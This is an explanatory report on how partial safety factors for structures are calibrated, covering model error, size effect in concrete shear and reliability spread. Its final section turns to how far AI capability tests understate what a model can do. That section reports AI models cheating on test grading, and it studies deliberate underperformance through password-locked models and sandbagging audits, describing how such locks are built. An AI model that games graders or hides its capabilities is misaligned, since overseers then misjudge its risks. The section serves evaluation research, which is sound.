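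Martinolli and Taras combine the errors in the load effect and the resistance instead of estimating each separately. Whether a member survives depends on the ratio θR/θE, the resistance error divided by the load-effect error. If both errors have a V of 0.10 and are independent, the ratio has a V of about 0.14. If they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.5, the ratio's V is only 0.10, and two separate factors would provide more margin than necessary. With a correlation of −0.5, the ratio's V would be 0.17, and separate factors would provide too little margin.

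This approach is weak because it uses a simulation in place of a test. Comparing a simple model with a refined one measures the difference between them but does not reveal any error they share. JCSS says that comparing models "may help to defend certain propositions", which is a much weaker claim than saying it measures the error. The blind predictions for concrete members showed that a model validated against known results can still be inaccurate. The problem may be smaller here, because steel girders in bending are easier to simulate than concrete in shear.

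### Why sudden failures are worse

The consequences of a wrong analysis depend on what happens when the first section reaches its limit. Suppose the designer of the 10 m beam gives it exactly the calculated resistances, 200 kNm at each end and 100 kNm at midspan, but the real moments under full load would be 170 kNm at the ends and 130 kNm at midspan. Midspan then reaches its limit at 77% of the full load.

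If the steel at midspan yields and keeps its force, the error in the analysis does almost no harm. The ends take the rest, and the beam can still carry the full load because 200 and 100 add up to the required 300 kNm. If midspan breaks suddenly, each end would have to resist 231 kNm on its own. It can resist only 200, so the beam collapses at 77% of the load.

Yu studied this problem in textile-reinforced concrete, in which meshes of carbon or glass fibre replace the steel bars. The fibres break without yielding, so the internal forces can redistribute little if they were estimated poorly. Yu therefore focused on load-effect error when calibrating the factors for bending in this material. Concrete members without stirrups are similarly brittle in shear.

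### What the error is worth in the shear calibration

Slobbe and colleagues repeated their calibration of the Eurocode shear formula without load-effect error, changing nothing else, and the optimal resistance factor fell from 1.53 to 1.42. A committee that ignored the error would therefore allow about 8% more shear resistance, which Slobbe and colleagues warn can be unsafe. For the formula as printed, the equivalent factor would fall from 1.80 to 1.68, still well above the code's 1.5.

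The researchers kept the load factors at their code values, so any extra margin for error in the analysis had to go into a resistance factor. They say it would be better to calibrate all the factors together, which would let the load factors provide more of that margin.

Calibration studies differ on whether to include load-effect error. Among the earlier studies that Slobbe and colleagues compare, Sørensen includes neither load-model nor load-effect error, Pacheco includes only load-effect error, and Meinen and Steenbergen include both. Others include a single load-model error, and it is often impossible to tell what it covers. The choice of which errors to include may alone make two published factors for the same formula differ by several per cent.

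The 8% also depends on the scatter, V = 0.10, which was borrowed from frames. The calibration is for slabs. The frame value is a fair substitute for a slab that spans in one direction under an even load, but it is more doubtful for a bridge slab under a truck's wheels. If V were 0.15, the factor would be about 1.67, according to a rough lognormal calculation that reproduces the step from 1.42 to 1.53.

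Bias could have the opposite effect. Slobbe and colleagues point out that cautious assumptions about the supports may make the calculated load effects larger on average than the real ones. An average θ of 0.93 would cancel the increase from 1.42 to 1.53.

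## Does the finished factor deliver the intended safety?

A partial factor can miss its safety target because the tests behind it do not represent real members, or because the calculation that derived the factor from those tests was too crude. Critics have found examples of both. Defenders usually reply that structures designed with these factors rarely collapse.

### Small specimens and large members

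Most laboratory specimens are small beams on two supports with one or two point loads, because large ones are expensive and few laboratories can break them. Most of the 744 shear specimens that Slobbe and colleagues used were less than 500 mm deep, whereas the foundation slab of a tall building can be several metres thick.

Depth matters because a deep concrete member without stirrups fails at a lower shear stress (force divided by area) than a shallow one made of the same materials. This size effect means that doubling the depth less than doubles the strength.

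Code formulas differ in how they treat this. The first-generation Eurocode 2 multiplies the shear strength by

k = 1 + √(200/d), but not more than 2

where d is the effective depth in millimetres. The 2010 Model Code formula contains the term 1300/(1000 + kdg × z) instead. The American formula in use before 2019 had no term for depth at all. The table gives the shear stress at failure by each formula, relative to a member 300 mm deep with the same strain. It assumes that kdg is 1 and z is 0.9d.

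| Effective depth | American, before 2019 | Eurocode 2 | Model Code 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 mm | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 mm | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 mm | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 4,000 mm | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

At a depth of 500 mm, the two European formulas give almost the same result, but at 4 m the Eurocode figure is 2.4 times the Model Code's. Tests on specimens less than 500 mm deep can't show which is right.

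Tests of very deep members are rare. The 4 m deep strip from the 2015 Toronto prediction contest was the deepest member tested in shear to that date, according to Bentz and Collins (2018) in *The Toronto Size Effect Series*. The previous record was a 3 m thick slab in Japan (University of Toronto, *Shear brilliance*). Collins and colleagues also tested a companion strip 300 mm deep, and the pair extended a series of 17 earlier tests. They concluded that the 2014 American code, whose shear rules came from small specimens, can dangerously overestimate the strength of very thick slabs without stirrups. In *Size Effect of Slender and Thick Reinforced Concrete Members Without Transverse Reinforcement*, simulations of beams between 1 and 4 m deep also show that the failure stress falls steadily with depth, though a simulation is weaker evidence than a test.

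A single deep beam can pass its strength test even if a substantial share of similar beams would fail. Bažant and Yu (2009), in *Does Strength Test Satisfying Code Requirement for Nominal Strength Justify Ignoring Size Effect*, discuss a Toronto beam 925 mm deep. Its strength was slightly below the American formula's prediction and comfortably above the design value, which is 0.75 times the prediction. If beams of this depth typically reach 0.98 of the prediction, with a coefficient of variation V of 0.20, about one in eleven would be weaker than the design value.

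Supports and loading also affect the comparison. Under a point load, the shear force stays almost constant between the load and the support, so a critical crack can form close to the load, where bending has stretched the steel most. In a slab that rests on two supports under an even load, shear is largest near the supports, where there is little bending. By the Model Code formula, a strain of 0.0002 gives nearly twice the shear strength of a strain of 0.001. The usual point-load test therefore probably underestimates the shear strength of simple slabs under even loads. It represents continuous slabs better, because their largest shear and largest bending occur together over the inner supports.

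### The choice of database

Even among ordinary beams, the answer depends on which tests researchers choose. Sýkora and colleagues list three studies of the Eurocode formula for shear without stirrups, with V between 0.13 and 0.33. The table adds the 744 tests and shows the model factor each set would give with α = 0.8 and β = 3.8.

| Tests | Average θ | V | Model factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 1.58 |
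| 193 | 1.02 | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 744 | 1.14 | 0.24 | 1.82 |
| 718 | 1.75 | 0.33 | 1.56 |

The set of tests with the most scatter gives the lowest factor because its average is so high. That average may be too high because someone left a safety factor of 1.5 in the formula. If so, the correct factor is about 2.3. A committee could therefore defend any factor from 1.6 to 2.3 by citing a published set of tests.

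Slobbe and colleagues attribute such differences to the choice of database and of probability distribution. Whether a choice is sensible can depend on its purpose. The V of 0.13, for example, is reasonable for slender beams but of little use for short spans, which that study left out.

Published figures can also differ because researchers count different things as model error. Köhler and colleagues give concrete in compression an average θ of 0.97 and a V of 0.14, while the draft Model Code gives 1.02 and 0.07. The two agree once the Model Code's model error is combined with its uncertainty about the strength of concrete in the finished structure, since 1.02 × 0.95 is 0.97 and √(0.07² + 0.12²) is 0.14. An engineer who used the 0.14 and then allowed separately for uncertainty about the concrete's strength in the finished structure would count that uncertainty twice.

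Adding more tests helps only if they fill gaps in the database. The extra margin that Annex D of EN 1990 requires for small samples depends on the number of tests and disappears at 100, whatever the specimens were like. Slobbe and colleagues point out that any bias in the database carries over into the fitted distribution. One gap is in lightly reinforced members, for which the Eurocode sets a minimum shear strength. In a slab 200 mm deep with 30 MPa concrete, this minimum governs when there is less than about 0.4% steel, but it governed in only seven of the 744 tests.

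### Beyond the tested range

Annex D treats the result of a test evaluation as valid only for the specifications and loading that the tests covered. To apply the result more widely, engineers need additional information from earlier tests or theory. If the tests did not sufficiently cover an influence such as size or the duration of loading, the calculation model has to account for it.

Codes sometimes have to cover thick slabs outside the tested range, because people build them. For these, the new Eurocode 2 relies on its theory of crack widths, which is a better basis for extrapolation than the old fitted coefficient because it gives a physical cause for the trend. But even if the theory predicts the right trend, its errors could still scatter more at 4 m than at 400 mm, and there are too few deep tests to measure that scatter. The code's factor for shear, γV, is based on the same model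 error at every depth.

Another solution is to depend less on the formula. Collins and colleagues found that even the minimum amount of stirrups makes thick slabs much stronger and lets them deform much further before failing. Stirrups cost money and are awkward to place in a thick slab, but they protect against an error in the size effect even if no one knows how large the error is.

### Do the fixed α values matter?

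The first complaint about the arithmetic is that EN 1990 uses fixed sensitivity factors, α, of 0.8 for resistance and 0.7 for action effects. Slobbe and colleagues calculated α separately for thousands of shear designs and found the fixed pair "greatly inaccurate" for most of them. Under traffic loads, α² for model error alone was about 0.70, more than the 0.64 that EN 1990 assigns to the whole resistance. It fell as low as 0.25 under two large variable loads, such as wind and floor loads.

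Large errors in α can nevertheless cause small errors in β. If the resistance and the action effect are both normally distributed, a member designed exactly to the fixed values has

β = 3.8 × (0.8 × αR + 0.7 × αE)

where αR and αE are the true sensitivity factors, taken as positive numbers whose squares add up to 1.

| True αR | True αE | Resulting β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 3.8 |
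| 0.8 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The fixed values meet the target whenever the true αR is between about 0.49 and 0.93, as it is for most of the shear designs. They cover this range because their squares add up to 1.13 (0.8² + 0.7²), slightly more than the squares of the true values, which add up to 1.

Outside this range, the shortfall can be serious. EN 1990 allows the fixed values until the standard deviation of the action effect reaches 7.6 times that of the resistance. At that limit β is only 3.0, which means a failure probability of about 1 in 800 instead of the intended 1 in 14,000. Slobbe and colleagues accept that the fixed values might work well on average, but advise caution where variable loads dominate.

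The fixed α also does not explain why the Eurocode shear formula has a factor of only 1.5 when it needs 1.80. With α at 0.8, the simple calculation gives 1.82 for the same 744 tests, almost the same as the 1.80 from the full calibration. The closeness is partly luck, because the full calibration also includes the loads and uses a one-year target. But a committee that had applied the simple calculation to these tests would have noticed that 1.5 was too low.

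### The simplified formula against fuller methods

The second complaint is about Annex A of the new Eurocode 2, which lets engineers adjust partial factors with a short formula. Feiri and colleagues checked the formula on two invented examples in which the resistance is the product of three random quantities and the partial factor is 1.60. They calculated β for each example in four ways.

| Method | First example | Second example |
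|---|---|---|
| Annex A of the new Eurocode 2 | 4.29 | 4.98 |
| Annex D of EN 1990 | 4.18 | 4.92 |
| First-order reliability method | 3.66 | 4.62 |
| Monte Carlo simulation | 3.57 | 4.56 |

The first-order method searches for the most likely combination of values that causes failure and approximates the failure condition there. The simulation draws many random combinations, mostly from the region where failures happen, and uses them to estimate the failure probability.

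In the first example, the simplified formula gives a failure probability of about 1 in 110,000 and the simulation gives about 1 in 5,600, a twentyfold difference. In the second example, the difference is about eightfold. Feiri and colleagues conclude that the simplified method gave the least conservative results and may lead to unsafe designs.

They trace the weakness to an older method on which both annexes are based. It replaces the failure condition with a straight-line approximation at the average values of the inputs, although failures occur far from the average. Rewriting the condition in an equivalent form can also change β. In one demonstration, three equivalent versions gave three different values of β.

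That is a fair criticism of the older method, but most of the gap in these examples comes from the choice of distribution. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the straight line is exact for three lognormal quantities, and a simulation using them would have agreed closely with Annex D. Feiri and colleagues assumed normal distributions, which make very low strengths more likely. Only the step from 4.29 to 4.18, or from 4.98 to 4.92, comes from the additional simplification in Annex A.

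Under the usual lognormal assumption, Annex A overstates β by only about 0.1 in these examples. But Annex A gives no distribution types for its variables, so an engineer who uses it may not realise that the result depends on one. JCSS recommends calculating failure probabilities with standardised distributions. This makes designs comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the standard distribution is accurate for the weakest member in a thousand.

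The inputs affected β more than the method did. In Feiri and colleagues' second example, raising the V of the most influential quantity from 0.06 to 0.15 lowered β from about 5 to about 3, whichever method they used. Published values of V for a single shear formula differ by more than this increase, so better data would improve a factor more than a better algorithm would.

### Fitting to past practice

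Code writers can answer many of these objections by pointing out that they fitted the early factors to older designs that had performed well. According to Taras (2021), engineers have around 70 years of experience with ordinary steel grades at essentially the same notional level of safety, provided the assumed loads were representative.

Fitting to old designs also cancels some errors in the statistics. Suppose an old factor of 1.5 has worked well and resistance is the only uncertainty. The true V of the resistance is 0.10, but a code writer believes it is 0.15. The code writer then calculates that the old designs have a β of ln(1.5)/0.15, or 2.7, when the correct value is 4.05. If the code writer takes 2.7 as the target for new designs, the required factor is exp(2.7 × 0.15), which is 1.5 again, so the mistake about V does not change the factor.

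It does harm once something changes. If a better formula reduces V to 0.08, and researchers measure this correctly, the code writer will set the new factor at exp(2.7 × 0.08), or 1.24. Keeping the old level of safety would take exp(4.05 × 0.08), or 1.38. A good record therefore supports the combination of formula, factor and type of structure that produced it. It gives much less support to any one part alone, and hardly any to a slab three times as thick as those in the record.

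### What happens when hidden safety disappears

Hidden safety, the unstated margin in cautious formulas and load models, is one reason for the good record. Engineers can lose it by making their calculations more accurate. Teichgräber (2024) measured this loss in *On the edge of structural code development*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich.

More accurate models remove a cautious bias, which makes members smaller and raises the failure probability. They also reduce scatter, so fewer members are much too weak, which lowers the failure probability. Teichgräber calculated the net effect for the Eurocode's wind load, which is the product of four components, by replacing each component with the result of local wind records, wind-tunnel tests or similar methods while keeping the partial factors the same.

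| Component replaced | Average member size, relative to Eurocode | Average failure probability, relative to Eurocode | Extra factor needed on wind load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure at the site | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Effect of terrain and height | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 |
| Effect of the building's shape | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Gusts and vibration | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 |

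With all four models replaced by better ones, the structures were about four times as likely to fail. An extra factor of 1.20 on the wind load restores the original average safety, and the members are then still 30% smaller than those designed to the Eurocode. The better models therefore save material, but part of the initial saving came from reduced safety.

The first two rows differ although Teichgräber assumed in both that the true value averages 80% of the Eurocode's. Local records reduce the V of the wind pressure from 0.30 to 0.10, which nearly makes up for the lost bias. The terrain coefficient has less scatter to remove, so the fall in its V, from 0.15 to 0.05, makes up for less of the bias. Records from 265 German weather stations support the assumed bias in wind pressure, as the true value there averages 82% of the Eurocode's. Teichgräber found no data to check the bias in the terrain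 coefficient, so the threefold increase in failure probability is much less certain.

A second case study covers 27 variants of a concrete motorway bridge. Designing them for simulated traffic instead of the Eurocode's traffic load saved 29% of the steel on average and raised the calculated probability of collapse by nearly seven orders of magnitude. The probabilities still stayed between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 billion. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on the extreme tails of assumed distributions, but they suggest a large reserve in the Eurocode's traffic load.

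That reserve does not make up for the shear formula's low factor, because Slobbe and colleagues had already allowed for a cautious traffic load when they found the factor too low for the target. In their calibration, the load in the code has only about a 1 in 47,000 chance of being exceeded in any year.

### How even is the safety?

The most direct way to check the finished factors is to design many members to the code and calculate β for each. Köhler and colleagues did this for the second-generation Eurocodes with 810 design cases, covering steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations. The new EN 1990 offers three rules for combining permanent and variable loads, and each country chooses one. The simplest applies the full factors to both loads. The other two require separate checks with one of the loads reduced or left out, and the worse result governs.

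| Load combination rule | Average β | Standard deviation of β |
|---|---|---|
| Full factors on both loads (8.12) | 3.74 | 0.46 |
| Either load reduced (8.13) | 3.51 | 0.39 |
| Permanent load alone, or reduced with the variable load (8.14) | 3.48 | 0.37 |

The averages are weighted by how common each type of member is. The first average is close to the target of 3.8, but the last implies a failure probability of about 1 in 4,000 over 50 years, three and a half times the intended figure.

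The spread in reliability is a bigger problem than the average. Under the simplest rule, the reliability index β ranges from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000. Some members are far weaker than intended, and others contain material that adds little safety. Much of the spread arises because wind, snow and floor loads share a factor of 1.5 although their uncertainties differ greatly. When Köhler and colleagues gave each load its own factor, the standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

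Other studies also find wide variation. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports averages that, unlike those of Köhler and colleagues, generally exceed the target, but the scatter is large and a "non-negligible" share of designs falls below the target. JRC compared members designed with different countries' chosen values and found a β of 2.9 for a composite slab in Latvia and 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. It still judged the general level of reliability good, partly because a whole structure is normally more reliable than one of its members.

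Köhler and colleagues caution against reading too much into the shortfall, since it depends on many assumptions. They add that nobody has reported higher failure rates in roughly 20 years of using the first-generation Eurocodes, which already let countries choose among the same three rules. That is reassuring about large errors, but small ones would hardly show up in failure records. Among 10,000 members loaded to their design limit for 50 years, the expected number of failures is 0.7 at the target reliability and 2.5 at a β of 3.48. Investigators would have to pick out those few failures from all the collapses caused by human error, which the calculation excludes.

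The 810 cases also leave out shear in concrete, where model error is largest. The concrete members in the study fail only by crushing or bending, so an average near the target doesn't show whether slabs without stirrups meet it.

Experts also haven't settled what the target should be. The values in JCSS's *Target Reliability* come from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures, and the committee calls them tentative. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) say in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* that targets and load factors for the second-generation Eurocodes are still under discussion.

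### Failures that nobody modelled

A test-to-prediction ratio can measure the error only for a kind of failure that somebody has already thought of and written a formula for. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a wind of less than 70 km/h. Its designers had checked the steady push of the wind, which the bridge could easily resist, but not the twisting oscillation that the wind set up in its slender deck. Tests of its resistance to a steady push would have given an excellent average and a small V, but no number of them would have shown that the oscillation could destroy the bridge.

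The normal rules for compiling a database can hide such failures. A study of shear rightly excludes beams that fail in bending, which can go into the bending database instead. But there is no database for a beam that fails in a way nobody expected, and if researchers discard it as a faulty test, they lose the best evidence that a formula is missing.

Partial factors give some unintended protection. A member with a large margin against bending may also resist a type of failure its designer overlooked, if that failure depends on the same dimensions and materials. Nobody can calculate how much protection this gives, and lighter, more closely optimised structures will have less of it.

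Codes therefore also contain rules that do not depend on predicting the failure. Teichgräber notes that the ordinary checks cover well-defined failures in individual members and typically do not analyse the system as a whole. EN 1990 separately requires that an explosion, an impact or a human error not cause damage out of proportion to the original event. Engineers meet this requirement by tying the parts of a building together, providing other paths for the load if one member is lost, and choosing members that bend visibly before they break.

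## How far do AI capability tests understate what a model can do?

Developers and governments test how well AI models can do tasks such as writing software or finding weaknesses in a computer network. Like any measurement, a test score has an error. A model that scores 40% might have scored 70% with clearer instructions, better tools or more time.

Engineers find the error in a beam formula by loading a beam until it breaks. No comparable test shows the most an AI model can do, so researchers compare one model's scores under weaker and stronger test conditions, or train a model to hide a capability they have already measured and see how much of it a test recovers.

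### What a score depends on

Most of these tests are of language models, which take in text and produce text. The tester chooses the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use (such as a web browser or a program that runs its code), the number of attempts and the amount of computing. For longer tasks the tester also needs a harness, or scaffold, which is software that passes the model's decisions to the test, returns the results, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, often on examples of the task.

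Elicitation means using all these methods to bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test brings out and the capability the model has.

A capability test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. A model that scores 70% can do at least that well, and a better setup might raise the score. Similarly, if a beam breaks in bending during a shear test, its shear strength is at least the shear force it carried.

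*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration", and that most claims in the research literature leave it out. The paper calls the resulting error in published work the publication elicitation gap. The gap may also depend on when a paper appears, what access the researchers had to the model, and how fully they report their methods.

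Scores can also be too high. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, used an AI system to review how OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoned during tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating. A model that exploits a flaw in the marking gets credit for a skill it may not have. Models could also underperform deliberately, but the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing so.

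Fine-tuning makes the gap harder to define because training can add capability as well as reveal it. Suppose that 20 worked examples raise a model's score on chemistry questions from 30% to 60%. Twenty examples contain too little chemistry to teach the subject, so most of it was probably in the model already, and the training mainly changed how the model presents its answers. If the same rise takes 50,000 examples, much of it may come from chemistry that the training added. In that case, the original score would not have understated what the model could do at the time.

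### One model, two harnesses

The clearest recent comparisons use ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games. The model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it completes the levels compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in July 2026, although it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the poor result to the harness. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they act and to keep that reasoning throughout a conversation. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters,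 the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI ran the model again with two settings from its own products. One retained the private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public set of games the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. (Comparing the 38.3% with the leaderboard's 7.8% would exaggerate the effect, because the 38.3% comes from the public games, on which the official harness gave 13.3%.)

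OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, found an even larger difference in percentage points when it ran a later OpenAI model both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for its standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and for a "provider adapter", which preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize repeated the comparison at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

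| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Adapter score / standard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 1.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 1.7 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 2.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 5.6 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 2.7 |

The effort setting changes the score by a factor of more than three with the standard harness but hardly affects it with the adapter, so the measured gap depends on which weak setup the tester starts from. On the standard harness, the model also did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

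Extra spending does not explain the higher scores. At maximum effort, the run with the adapter cost about $17,000, while the standard run cost about $26,000. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, the one with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a wider gap between the two scores.

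| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, best scores | 62.7% | 99.9% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 1.4 |

The ratios for the stronger models are smaller partly because no score can exceed 100%. A model that scores 70.3% on the standard harness cannot have a ratio above 1.42, even if it could master much harder games. Anyone using such ratios to set a safety allowance would first have to account for this ceiling.

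The harness can also change which model appears best. On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's published list of results, which gives one score per model, GPT-6.2 has 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.7%.

### Which score is the right one?

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard harness after OpenAI's experiment, saying that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize also holds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI recommends tests that match how people use its models.

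Both positions are reasonable, because the two scores measure different things. The standard score measures how well a model performs when it has to keep its own notes, and 70.3% is not an underestimate of that. But it seriously understates what people could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, since OpenAI's customers can turn on the same settings.

ARC Prize now reports both results with labels. It published both for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, but OpenAI's announcement of an "AGI era" relied on the 99.9% result, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

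Ignoring the labels also makes progress between models look faster than it was. ARC Prize's list shows 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a rise of 92 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness, so about 55 points came from a better model and 37 from a better harness. The split would be different if the calculation began with the adapter, because GPT-5.6 Sol would also have scored higher with it. Either way, most of the rise was a real gain in capability, though a large part came from the harness.

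A still stronger setup makes it harder to separate the model's ability from what its tools contribute. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such tools.

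Ordinary users face the same problem but have no harness to compare. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls GPT-6.2 Astra highly useful to people who know how to "engage in ways that extract the intelligence", but reports that most feedback on it was negative.

### When the harness makes little difference

Programming tests show much smaller differences. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared several harnesses using the same two models. For either model, changing the harness changed the share of tasks solved by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance.

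The number of tokens used per solved task differed far more, by a factor of up to 40 between harnesses. This can affect scores when testers limit token use. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks in each of two harnesses with no token limit, but typically needs 50,000 tokens per task in one and 2 million in the other. With a limit of 500,000 tokens per task, the model would solve hardly any of them in the second harness and would appear to lack a skill that it has.

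The typical failures also differed between harnesses. Agents in one tended to fall into idle loops or run out of time, while agents in another had trouble checking their work or reached the turn limit. These patterns appeared with both models, so a tester who saw only one harness could easily mistake them for weaknesses of the model.

METR has checked whether its harnesses hold models back. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. One of its default harnesses, ReAct, lets the model act, see the result and act again. Another, Triframe, adds an advice step before every action. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these with two specialised programming harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5. Neither appeared to do better than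 METR's defaults.

The contrast with ARC-AGI-3 probably comes from what the harness removes. An agent that writes software saves its work in files, so it can reread that work even if it has lost its earlier reasoning. In the puzzle games, most of what the model has learned is in its reasoning, which the official harness deleted. A simple harness can therefore be good enough as long as it doesn't remove anything the task requires.

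Specialised harnesses may still help on some tasks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, because models had been run on it in both a specialised harness and a general one. The general harness requires the model to write Python code for every action, even searching the internet. The researchers found tentative evidence that specialised harnesses can outperform it, but most of their data come from harnesses built for particular tests, with only a handful of general ones for comparison.

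Agreement between METR's harnesses and the commercial ones is reassuring, though all of them could still understate what a model can do. An outside tester also knows less than the developer about how a model learned to work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR based its risk assessment partly on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation and the capabilities it expected. The ARC-AGI-3 results show why a tester might want that information, since OpenAI already knew that its models worked best when they kept their reasoning. But a tester that uses it depends on the company whose model it is judging.

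### Hiding a capability and trying to recover it

These comparisons all measure the gap between a weak setup and a stronger one, but even the stronger one may not show everything the model can do. To measure the whole gap, researchers need a model whose capability they know. They can create one by training a capable model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and this is the closest any AI test comes to measuring a beam's strength by breaking it. The researchers then try to reach that score without the password.

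*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) explains how to password-lock a model. The researchers collect answers to a set of problems from a weak model and a strong one. They then train the locked model to imitate the weak answers when it sees only the problem, and the strong answers when the password appears both before and after the problem. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

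A model might learn to do well in response to any unusual sentence. To prevent this, 80% of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as "My car is in the shop," and the other 20% contained no password. Changing the real password barely affected the results.

The natural measure of success is the share of the hidden capability that a method recovers:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

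Suppose a locked model scores 10% without its password and 50% with it. A tester who raises the score to 42% without the password has recovered 32 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 80%. In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the full capability, and training on one kind of problem could unlock others. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, still often worked.

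These locks may have been unusually easy to break. Hofstätter and colleagues made a tougher one for *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by adapting circuit breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's internal processing instead of only teaching it to give worse answers. On multiple-choice questions, well-designed prompts recovered the capability from both kinds of locked model. Steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered what the tougher lock had hidden. A tester who relied on prompts would have recovered the hidden capability on the multiple-choice questions but not on the programming task, and the scores would not have revealed the failure.

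In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to tell them apart from normal models. Prompting was unreliable. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes raised the normal models' scores too. It was therefore hard to tell whether a higher score after training reflected a hidden capability or an ordinary improvement.

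These experiments are better evidence about methods than about the size of the gap in normal models. They support fine-tuning over prompting when the tester has enough access to fine-tune the model, which outside testers often lack. But the researchers chose how much capability to hide and how to hide it. A normal model has no password, and its untapped capability may depend on a tool or a way of working that nobody has thought of yet, so a method that recovers 100% of the hidden capability in a locked model might not do so in a normal one.

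### Expressing the gains as training compute

A 10-point improvement on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a 25-point improvement on a programming test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) to get the same improvement.

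Suppose that scores on a test rise by 20 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If a better prompt raises the score by 14 points, the compute-equivalent gain is

10^(14/20) = 5

A gain of 26 points would correspond to a factor of 20. These factors depend on how much scores rise with compute. If a tenfold increase in compute normally added 40 points, the same 14-point gain would correspond to a factor of only 2.2.

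Davidson and colleagues reviewed five types of published enhancements: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of selecting the best of several answers, and ways of generating better training data. Most improved scores by more than using five times the training compute would have, and some by more than using twenty times would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

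These factors cannot be multiplied together, because the researchers ran no experiments of their own and different enhancements help with different tasks. A better prompt and a better harness may also fix the same problem. Not every gain is part of an elicitation gap, either. Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser, one of the paper's examples, may teach it something new, and generating better training data often will.

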